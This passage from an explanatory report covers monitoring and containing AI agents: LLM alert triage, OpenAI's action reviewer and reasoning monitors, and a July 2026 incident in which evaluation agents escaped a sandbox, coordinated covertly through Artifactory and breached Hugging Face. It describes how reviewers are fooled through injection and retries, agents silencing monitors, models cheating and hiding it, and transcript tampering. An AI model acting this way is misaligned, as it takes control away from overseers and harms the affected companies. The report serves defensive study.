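Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and commits to a verdict. A second sees the evidence, but not the first agent's private reasoning, and challenges that verdict. A third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and its false-positive rate, calculated from the published totals, was about 1.2%.

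The improvement is large, but the alerts were easier to separate than one would think from these numbers. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Software that treated only the alerts from those two rules as attacks would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than the team of agents. On a network where broken links cause the same errors, this method would fail, and the agents might also do worse. The five original methods look poor by comparison, although newer models would probably do better.

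A model can also connect alerts that look unimportant on their own. Elastic sells a feature, Attack Discovery, that combines alerts from different machines into a single account of an attack. Elastic used mock data to demonstrate the feature on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, so the demonstration shows what the output looks like but not how often it is right.

On the shop's quiet day with five attacks, a language model could review the detector's 4.75 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If the model keeps 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, analysts receive about 4.3 correct alerts and 5 false ones. Precision rises from 4.5% to 46%, while the share of attacks that reach an analyst falls from 95% to 85.5%. The calculation assumes the model is no worse at judging sessions that fooled the first detector than other sessions.

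### Reviewing an action before it runs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, such as contacting an outside server. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that can approve or refuse these requests in the user's place. It considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. When it refuses, it gives a reason so that Codex can look for a safer way to continue.

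In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Without the reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

People do not review requests very carefully when they arrive that often. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which let it do almost anything a program can do. Others switched off the restrictions or approved commands they did not understand.

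The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is not quite a false-positive rate, because users may have approved some dangerous requests. On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task weakens security, sends data to the wrong place or does something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. Including deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

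OpenAI used artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in its real traffic, so the detection rates depend on how closely those cases resemble real ones. During testing, people and AI systems found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also checks only the actions that leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

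Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents disabled or silenced a monitor during ordinary engineering work, even though OpenAI already required the action reviewer for all internal use of Codex.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a purpose that isn't apparent from the action itself. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents considered using a leaked credential against Hugging Face and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A log of its network requests would not have contained that judgement.

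OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a language model could read another model's reasoning and find plans to cheat. It also showed that penalising such thoughts during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intentions. Training an agent to avoid a reasoning monitor's alerts may therefore remove the evidence the monitor depends on.

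OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July incident and described the new system on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four stages, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* explain:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for patterns in the model's internal calculations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
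2. A model reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, software compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

The early stages use little compute and filter out most of the traffic before it reaches the stages that use more. But each stage can discard a real attack. If the probes catch 95% of attacks, the reviewer catches 90% of those it receives, and the investigator catches 95% of those the reviewer forwards, the three stages together catch only about 81%. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. In this example, that sample would add only 0.2 percentage points to the detection rate, so it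 is mainly useful for showing what the probes miss. Internal Codex traffic and traffic from training the most advanced models skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer.

The reviewer reads that traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. This may be soon enough to catch an intrusion that takes days, but the shop's agent can issue a refund and finish its session before the review begins. To stop the refund, the shop would need to review the tool call before running it.

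### OpenAI's tests on the July incident

Neither the action reviewer nor the reasoning monitor was running on the evaluations from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested both on records of the incident. In its August technical report, OpenAI writes that the action reviewer "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one recorded run). It describes these experiments as preliminary and gives no counts. OpenAI also states that the version of the reasoning monitor deployed by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

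In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that the reconstruction was OpenAI's own, with no published independent validation.

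OpenAI ran all these tests with hindsight. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, for its review of earlier runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour seen in the incident. If the replay benefited from the same improvements, its success partly resembles a signature matching an attack that somebody has already analysed. The replay also covers only one incident, and one success in one independent trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 5%.

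A replay of an attack can't measure false alarms on ordinary work, and the recorded agents couldn't react to a refusal. They rarely gave up on a task, so a live agent might have tried another route after the reviewer blocked its first attempt.

A case from September is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. During training, a model used a misconfiguration in the domain name system to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. The case shows that the monitors can catch a new escape, but not how many they miss.

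### Repeated verdicts

A model reviewer is also non-deterministic, so it may approve an action that it refused earlier. If it refuses a harmful action 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an agent that submits the action ten times has a 65% chance of getting it approved at least once. Limiting the agent to three attempts reduces this to 27%. OpenAI automatically stops a Codex run after repeated refusals.

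The defender can also use repetition, by asking for several verdicts and following the majority. If each review independently catches an attack with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.9, the result is 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, or 97.2%. If false positives are independent, majority voting also lowers their rate from 1% to about 0.03%.

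Repeating a review doesn't help when the same input misleads the reviewer every time. Suppose 10% of attacks contain text that always fools the reviewer, and the reviewer always catches the others. A single review catches 90% of attacks, and so does a majority vote over any number of reviews. If instead only 5% of attacks always fool the reviewer, and each review has about a 94.7% chance of catching any other attack, a single review still catches 90% overall, but a majority vote of three catches 94.2%.

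Voting also makes a reviewer less accurate if the reviewer is wrong more often than right. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, a majority vote of three investigations caught 45.8% of attack alerts. The published totals imply that a single investigation of the same kind caught about 48.4%. The formula predicts a slight fall to 47.6%, although the comparison isn't exact because the three investigations ran at a higher temperature. The vote used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single-pass method, which caught 59.6%.

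The five methods in that experiment also tended to make the same mistakes. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have produced about 9 such cases. All five caught the same 32, compared with about 4 expected. This suggests that some alerts were much harder than others for GPT-4.1, however it organised the investigation. Passing on an alert if any method flagged it would have caught 88.4% of the attacks, but also sent analysts 14% of the harmless alerts.

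Different models disagree more, at least when one is much weaker. On the 35-alert set in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 31 times and GPT-4o mini 18 times. Each verdict was either "real" or "false alarm", so the two models must have disagreed on between 13 (37%) and 21 alerts. On the larger set, the range is 21 to 29 alerts out of 100. These totals do not show whether both models missed the same attack in the smaller set, which a defender would need to know before using one to check the other.

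### Text from the attacker

Prompt injection can manipulate a model reviewer just as it can manipulate the agent. A ticket that causes the support agent to issue a refund could also contain a false note that a manager has approved the refund. Telemetry can carry injections too, because an outsider can choose the web addresses and file names that appear in a server's logs.

Giving the reviewer different input from the agent's reduces this risk. The shop could show the reviewer the proposed refund, the order record and the refund policy, but not the ticket. This would hide the false approval, but also the customer's description of the cracked lid, so the reviewer could not tell whether the refund was deserved. Ordinary software could pass on a few fixed fields in place of the ticket, such as the type of complaint the customer selected from a menu. A thief could still select the wrong type,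 but couldn't use the menu to write instructions to the reviewer.

The agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer, because a confident explanation may make a bad action look sensible. The multi-agent system of Tsegai and colleagues hides the investigator's private reasoning from the agent that challenges it. In a smaller test, the system's separate judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts without overturning any correct ones. All the agents used the same model, so separating their roles and information helped even without a second model. The design also worked with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model.

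A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would fail if the model hid that reasoning. In July, Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) covered tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which five leading models all cheated and often did not mention it in their reasoning. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that written reasoning is becoming a less complete signal of what models are doing.

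The records can also be unreliable. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed from the July incident. OpenAI, however, maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors receive.

### Cost and shared blind spots

Reading every session also costs money. If each review takes about 5,000 tokens, as the single-pass method did per alert, the shop would need about 50 million tokens a day to review all 10,000 sessions. Reviewing only the 105 or so sessions that another detector flags would take about half a million, but the model couldn't catch attacks that the first detector missed. The shop could instead review every refund above a certain amount and a random sample of the rest. Action review also adds a delay, because the tool call has to wait for the verdict.

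A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same attacks, such as a forged email from a manager that both find convincing. A model from another company may help, but different models can still learn from similar text and accept the same false claim. The operator could measure the overlap by giving both models the same staged attacks and counting how many of one model's misses the other catches.

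Checks that do not use a language model are less likely to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. In OpenAI's monitoring system, network logs can contradict a transcript that looks harmless. Similarly, the shop's fixed rules can flag a refund or an email that looks harmless.

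If the model reviewer can override the shop's fixed rules, an attacker who misleads it can get a forbidden refund approved. The shop can prevent this by limiting the reviewer to refusing actions that the rules already allow. The rules would then still protect the shop if the reviewer were misled. Honest customers would still lose refunds when the reviewer refuses by mistake, so they would need a way to reach a person.

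## From alert to action: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Suppose the shop's detector flags every hijacked session within a minute. The thefts still continue until a person or some software acts on the alert. Five stages separate an attack from its end:

1. A signal is a record in the telemetry that is more likely during an attack than in ordinary use, such as a refund without a lookup.
2. An alert is software's decision that one or more signals deserve attention.
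3. Assessment means working out what caused the alert, how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do.
4. A decision is a choice about what to do, made by a person or program with the authority to do it. The choice may be to do nothing.
5. Containment carries out the decision, for example by withdrawing the support agent's access to the refund tool.

If an attack does harm at a steady rate, then

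loss = loss per hour × (time to alert + time to assess + time to decide + time to contain).

Suppose an attacker uses an injection to steal a $40 refund every five minutes, or $480 an hour. The alert appears after one minute, but an analyst doesn't open it for six hours and then needs 20 minutes to understand it. A manager takes another ten minutes to switch off the refund tool. The shop loses about $3,100, $8 of it in the minute before the alert. Detecting the attack twice as fast would save $4, while halving the six-hour wait would save $1,440.

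How long an alert waits depends on its rank in the queue. On the shop's quiet day, the detector raises about 105 alerts. At ten minutes each, one analyst can investigate 48 of them in an eight-hour shift. A sensible ranking uses the expected loss from each hour of waiting, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss per hour. A 5% chance of the refund theft has an expected loss of $24 an hour. A 2% chance that somebody has stolen the key to the order database, which could lose the shop $50,000 an hour, has an expected loss of $1,000 an hour. Ranking by probability alone would put the refund theft first.

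In the summer of 2026, detectors at both OpenAI and Hugging Face raised alerts about the same group of AI agents, but the stages after detection failed.

### OpenAI before the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must produce a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog.

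OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to May, when agents in separate training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep. Something on the research network was trying many connection points to see which would respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that the evaluation was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

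The responders had correctly identified the evaluation and the service, but they misjudged how serious the activity was and what to do about it. Their advice is easier to understand given that ExploitGym's tasks require hacking. An agent that scans its surroundings during such a test may be doing its job, so a port sweep is weak evidence of anything worse. The message board was stronger evidence, because agents in separate runs had no legitimate reason to cooperate. OpenAI now accepts, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

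Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the compromised copy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy with the known weaknesses fixed was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the public internet again.

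This containment was partial because it dealt with one server and the flaws that responders had found in it. The agents kept the same tasks and therefore the same reason to look for a way out. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Responders had come across the board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or understand its significance. By the afternoon of 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

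### Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily figures come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026).

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
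|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base outside |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between its servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and removing traces |

Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's systems would not have detected all of them at the time. Investigators later reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs, recovered from the outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's records.

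According to OpenAI, its agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on the Saturday. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. The last recorded action came about 46 hours after the first command.

Several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during this time, including the central log store and software that watches running programs. SANS notes that the early probes were individually too weak to trigger escalation. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' requests over several days without anyone reacting. Security software often logs a blocked attempt as informational because the defence worked. But an intruder who can retry easily will produce many blocked attempts before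 one succeeds, so a rising count deserves attention.

Weak signals from separate systems can be strong evidence together, and Hugging Face had a language model to connect them. Accounts of the timeline disagree about whether it did. The article by noze attributes the failure to the signals not being correlated during the attack. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that an AI security agent did correlate them, but the system misjudged how critical they were and did not notify the on-call staff. Kaspersky and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* also describe an alert that did not reach the people who could act on it.

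The evidence suggests that the software correlated the signals but ranked the resulting alert too low, so for some time nobody had a decision to make. In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that correlating signals had exposed the compromise. One of the repairs it listed was to the step after correlation, and a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In its own account, noze mentions that nobody raised the alert's criticality as they should have, and appears to infer from this that correlation was missing.

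ZenML says the error delayed the response, but none of the three accounts gives the length of the delay. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, which probably also slowed the response. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

CyberScoop argues that detection worked but came too late, and that human approval slows defenders down. The two companies' failures only partly support the point about approval. The delay at Hugging Face came from not asking a person at all, while people at OpenAI looked at the alert on 27 June and chose to let the evaluation continue.

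On 13 July, once its team was involved, Hugging Face shut down the part of its dataset-processing service through which the agents had entered and cut off their access to the internal network. It published its statement on 16 July, which Tech Trenches mistakenly gives as the date of containment. The only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents had also taken credentials and internal source code.

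### Hosted models refuse the forensic work

To decide which credentials to replace, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had taken. It first sent the attack records to leading commercial models hosted by their makers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. Tech Trenches identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and says they refused much of the work.

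The refusals are hard to avoid if a provider judges only the text, because an investigator and an attacker can send the same text. Google had the opposite problem when an attacker got help from Gemini by posing as a contestant in a hacking competition.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, and ran a compressed version on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says analysis by language models took hours instead of the usual days.

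The agents had disguised much of the stolen data, so a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the team recovered with GLM-5.2's help. If Hugging Face had relied on that scan to choose which credentials to replace, most of the exposed ones could have stayed valid. The company replaced credentials more widely as a precaution, including some for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed.

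The logs were also difficult to interpret. SANS describes more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. It recommends rebuilding systems from copies known to be clean rather than trying to reconstruct an attack path that the agents may have partly hallucinated. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised clusters and also reconstructed the attack.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. It does not regard the refusals as an argument against safeguards. Tech Trenches doubts that many companies could follow the advice, since Hugging Face owns suitable hardware and employs people who deploy models for a living. The alternative is to apply for one of the programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI vet security workers and then relax some restrictions for them. A company would need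 to do this in advance too, because vetting takes too long to complete during an attack.

The refusals affected only the investigation. They came after the model that sorted Hugging Face's telemetry had flagged the compromise, and after the failure to call anyone.

### How OpenAI discovered its part

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data.

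At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual calls to its identity systems. Actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered the alert. They were separate from the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's report mentions no alert at OpenAI during that intrusion.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 entries from a store of passwords and keys and took control of a server outside their container.

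In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards, and blocked ExploitGym from running. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Both companies had also found the same outside storage account.

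Full containment, which requires knowing where every copy of an agent is, took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the intrusion. On 29 July it found another version of the model still running and shut that down as well.

The account of OpenAI's alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Redwood Research and METR independently examined the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, according to METR (2026). That period excludes the events of May and the response from 19 July onwards.

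### Two other network alarms

Ordinary network security has exposed agents' conduct elsewhere. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers on training an agent called ROME, describes one case. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. When the violations kept returning, they compared the firewall's timestamps with records of the training runs and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own tool calls. A network alarm also exposed what an agent was doing during testing at the UK's AI Security Institute.

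A firewall can show that a server made a forbidden connection, but not which agent caused it or why. Alibaba's team could work out both only because they had also kept the agent's traces. OpenAI's responders similarly linked a port sweep to an evaluation on 27 June, but this did not lead them to stop the run.

### What other defences might have changed

Most answers to this question are conjecture, because nobody can rerun the events of summer 2026 with different defences, but the dates are enough to settle a few.

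A better baseline would probably have made little difference on 27 June, because an alert had already fired. It might also have missed the message board. Agents first posted there on 12 May, so the board would have existed throughout a baseline period covering the 30 days before 26 June, and its use could have looked normal. A fixed rule is more promising than a better baseline. The agents built the board with credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. If those credentials had allowed downloading but not writing, that version of the board could not have existed. Whether the agents would have found another channel is conjecture.

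An automatic stop on 27 June would have ended the evaluation that caused the alert. It might not have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI could have fixed the visible problem and restarted, as it did ten days later.

METR traces the intrusion to ExploitGym runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations suspended, this intrusion would not have happened. A later one could still have happened unless OpenAI had used the suspension to find out why the agents were cooperating.

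OpenAI already had a fixed rule against internet access. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to connect, and the agent instead went through Artifactory, which the controls allowed. A separate firewall limiting Artifactory's own connections might have stopped it. A baseline of Artifactory's destinations might have flagged its connection to a public bug-tracking site the day before, though the baseline would have had only two days of data from the rebuilt server. Both suggestions are conjecture. OpenAI's claim that its newer reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning also rests on a replay after the event.

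For the Hugging Face intrusion, Kaspersky suggests comparing error counts with their historical baseline and temporarily blocking any account or machine that far exceeds it. Since Hugging Face already had an alert that nobody saw in time, the block would probably have helped more than another alert. Kaspersky also recommends flagging any credential that belongs to an internal machine but appears somewhere else, as happened in this attack. A fixed rule refusing such credentials would have blocked some of the agents' steps, but they changed routes so often that it is unclear whether the rule would have stopped them.

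About 5,000 of the 17,600 actions, including the download of source code, came after midnight UTC at the end of Saturday 11 July. Software that cut off the affected servers that evening might have prevented many of them. But the agents already held stolen credentials that they could use from their base outside Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have had to revoke those credentials too. The benefit also depends on when the alert fired.

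The clearest case for an automatic stop seems to be 19 July, when the agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. Stopping ExploitGym at 12:03 would have prevented this if the stop had worked. But OpenAI connected the alert with ExploitGym only later, so software acting at 12:03 could not have identified which evaluation to stop. It could have used the information in the alert to suspend the Artifactory accounts involved, though this might have interrupted other research that depended on them. OpenAI has since written rules for pausing suspicious work and is building tools to halt it by type.

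## Autonomous containment: what is cut off, when, and on whose authority

Software that reacts to an alert has to choose what to cut off, and most choices disrupt legitimate work, as suspending the Artifactory accounts on 19 July might have done.

Containment starts when somebody or something suspects an attack, and lasts until somebody lifts it or it expires. Prevention applies before any suspicion. For example, the shop's rule that emails may go only to the ticket's author covers every session, harmless or not. Shutdown is one form of containment, but it may not be enough, since a thief who has copied the agent's database key can still use it after the agent has stopped. Recovery comes later and covers repairs, such as cancelling stolen refunds and restoring deleted records.

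*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a scoring guide for agents that clean up after an incident. In the guide, containment includes any action that stops the harm from spreading or progressing, such as killing a process, revoking tokens, freezing accounts or blocking ports. An agent scores poorly on timeliness if it runs several diagnostic tools before cutting a malicious connection.

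### From slowing an agent to stopping every copy

| Measure | At the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Every refund waits an hour before the money leaves | The theft succeeds if nobody checks within the hour |
| Read-only mode | The agent can read tickets and orders but can't issue refunds or send emails | The agent keeps reading customers' data |
| Holding one action | One suspicious refund waits for a person | Other harmful actions in the session go ahead |
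| Pausing a session | One conversation freezes | The same injection works in another ticket |
| Revoking credentials | The agent's keys to the order database and refund system stop working | Keys that the agent created or passed on may still work |
| Isolating a network | The agent's server can reach only the security team's tools | Programs on the server keep running, and thieves can use stolen keys from elsewhere |
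| Stopping every copy | All sessions end and no new ones start | A copy that nobody listed keeps running |

The measures run roughly from mild to severe, but the disruption also depends on how widely the shop applies them. Putting the whole agent in read-only mode would leave about 3,000 customers a day without refunds, whereas pausing one session affects one customer.

Isolation software blocks all of a computer's network traffic except its connection to the security tools. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), explains that unplugging the computer's power would instead destroy evidence in its memory, and unplugging its network cable would leave a remote security team unable to see anything.

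Stopping every copy requires a complete list of copies, which OpenAI did not have in July.

*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, sets a fixed order for containing an agent. When an anomaly is severe enough, software first copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage. It then attaches a policy to the agent's account that denies every request. Finally, it notifies the workflows that depend on the agent, so they can switch to a safe fallback. The software does not delete the account, because investigators may need it.

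Copying the evidence before revoking access protects it, but the agent keeps its access until the copy finishes. If a thief is using the agent to copy the order database, and the shop loses $50,000 an hour as a result, a 30-second copy costs the shop about $420. A copy that hangs would cost far more, so the shop needs a time limit after which the software revokes access anyway.

### What survives a restart

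Restarting an infected web server from a clean copy often removes the intruder, but an agent can remain compromised after a restart because much of what determines its behaviour is stored outside the running program. For example, an injection could make the support agent save a note in its long-term memory saying that customers who mention a blue kettle have pre-approved refunds. The next session would load that note even if the shop had replaced the model. AWS warns against the related mistake of stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, which lets somebody restart it with the same identity and permissions.

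*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers a compromise that stays dormant in a group of agents until something triggers it. Investigators who only compare the model's weights with a clean copy could miss the most likely hiding places, which include start-up prompts, plug-ins, tool descriptions, memory databases and summaries of earlier work. The paper therefore recommends containing the compromise first, by revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing connections, switching off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody knows where the hidden instruction is.

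Shared storage let OpenAI's agents pass what they had gained to other agents. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in later evaluations could find them. Stopping that agent would not have removed the credentials from the board.

A compromise can also survive in the model if training continues during the incident. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had been in training while the original board and the unintended internet access existed. This time they put messages in the names of folders, which the rebuilt server still allowed them to create, rather than in files. OpenAI doesn't show that the agents learned the idea during that training, but the timing makes it plausible. If they did, replacing the server could not have removed it.

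Credentials can remain valid after the agent that received them is stopped, especially if it has delegated its authority to others. The Binance attackers' program kept its rights after the halt on withdrawals. In Sharif's draft standard for agent events, revoking a parent agent automatically revokes all its descendants, but systems may rely on a stored copy of the revocation list for up to 24 hours in critical uses and seven days in others. A system could therefore keep accepting a revoked agent for a day, which at $50,000 an hour would cost up to $1.2 million. The shop would do better to check revocation for every refund and use stored copies only for harmless requests.

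Sibling agents share instructions, documents or memory, so one attack may compromise them all. If one copy of the support agent follows an injection in a shared help article, pausing that copy doesn't stop the others from reading the article. The shop would need to find out what the paused copy had read and block the source of the injection for every copy.

A system can still be compromised even if a rerun shows nothing wrong. Suppose the false note about refunds causes a theft in 5% of runs. An engineer who restarts the agent and replays ten tickets has a 60% chance of seeing no theft, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the note takes effect only when somebody mentions a blue kettle, replaying tickets that don't mention one will never reveal the problem.

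OpenAI had similarly reassuring evidence at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory server failed. About 35 hours later, an agent reached the internet through the same server, using a separate flaw that the agents had found. The failed attempts had shown only that certain requests no longer worked.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends rebuilding every changeable part of the system from a protected clean source, then restoring network access in stages after replacing credentials and running small tests. It also assumes that attackers will target the backups. Kutscher (2026), of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that ransomware groups already do this. He recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter and outside the company's main account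 system.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns a real attack. Let *L* be the loss that a measure would avoid in a real attack, after subtracting any disruption it causes, and *C* the cost of applying the measure when there is no attack. Containment gains *pL* on average and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose an alert suggests that somebody is stealing the order database through the support agent, and acting at once would avoid a loss of $50,000. If the alert is false, pausing the agent costs $2,000 in delayed service, while resetting its credentials costs $20,000, because other systems use them too and stop working until engineers update them. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of an attack exceeds 2,000/52,000, or 3.8%, and the reset is worthwhile if it exceeds 20,000/70,000, or 28.6%.

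On the shop's quiet day, an alert has a 4.5% chance of being real, which justifies only the pause. On average, the pause gains $340 per alert, while the reset would lose $16,850. The pause is only just worthwhile, and would stop being so if it prevented less than about 85% of the loss, perhaps because the thief had a second way in.

A pause can also give the shop time to gather evidence on whether to reset. If an independent signal as strong as the original alert appears during the pause, the probability of an attack rises to 82%, well above the 28.6% required for a reset. If an analyst finds an innocent explanation, the shop avoids an expensive and unnecessary reset.

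The calculation treats each alert separately, which can be misleading if alerts are frequent. Suppose the $2,000 pause stops the whole agent for 15 minutes. At the rate of 105 alerts a day, the running agent would raise one about every 14 minutes, so it would be paused for roughly half of each day. A second pause in the same morning would probably cost more than the first, because customers would already be waiting. Pausing only the suspicious session avoids this problem, provided the attack is confined to that session.

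*L* also depends on what would happen if the software didn't act. If a person would stop the theft five minutes later, an automatic stop saves only five minutes of losses. The table assumes that the theft costs $50,000 an hour and that the person would make the right decision.

| Time until a person would act | Loss avoided by acting at once | Probability needed for the pause | Probability needed for the reset |
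|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $4,167 | 32% | 83% |
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 hour | $50,000 | 3.8% | 29% |
| 6 hours | $300,000 | 0.7% | 6.3% |

When a responder is available within five minutes, the shop's 4.5% alert doesn't justify even an automatic pause. If nobody will look for six hours, the pause is clearly worthwhile and the reset is nearly worthwhile. A company could therefore give its software more authority at night and at weekends than during office hours.

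### The argument for acting without approval

Companies that sell automatic containment often argue that attacks have become too fast for people to approve each response. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Intruders can do serious harm within minutes of getting in.
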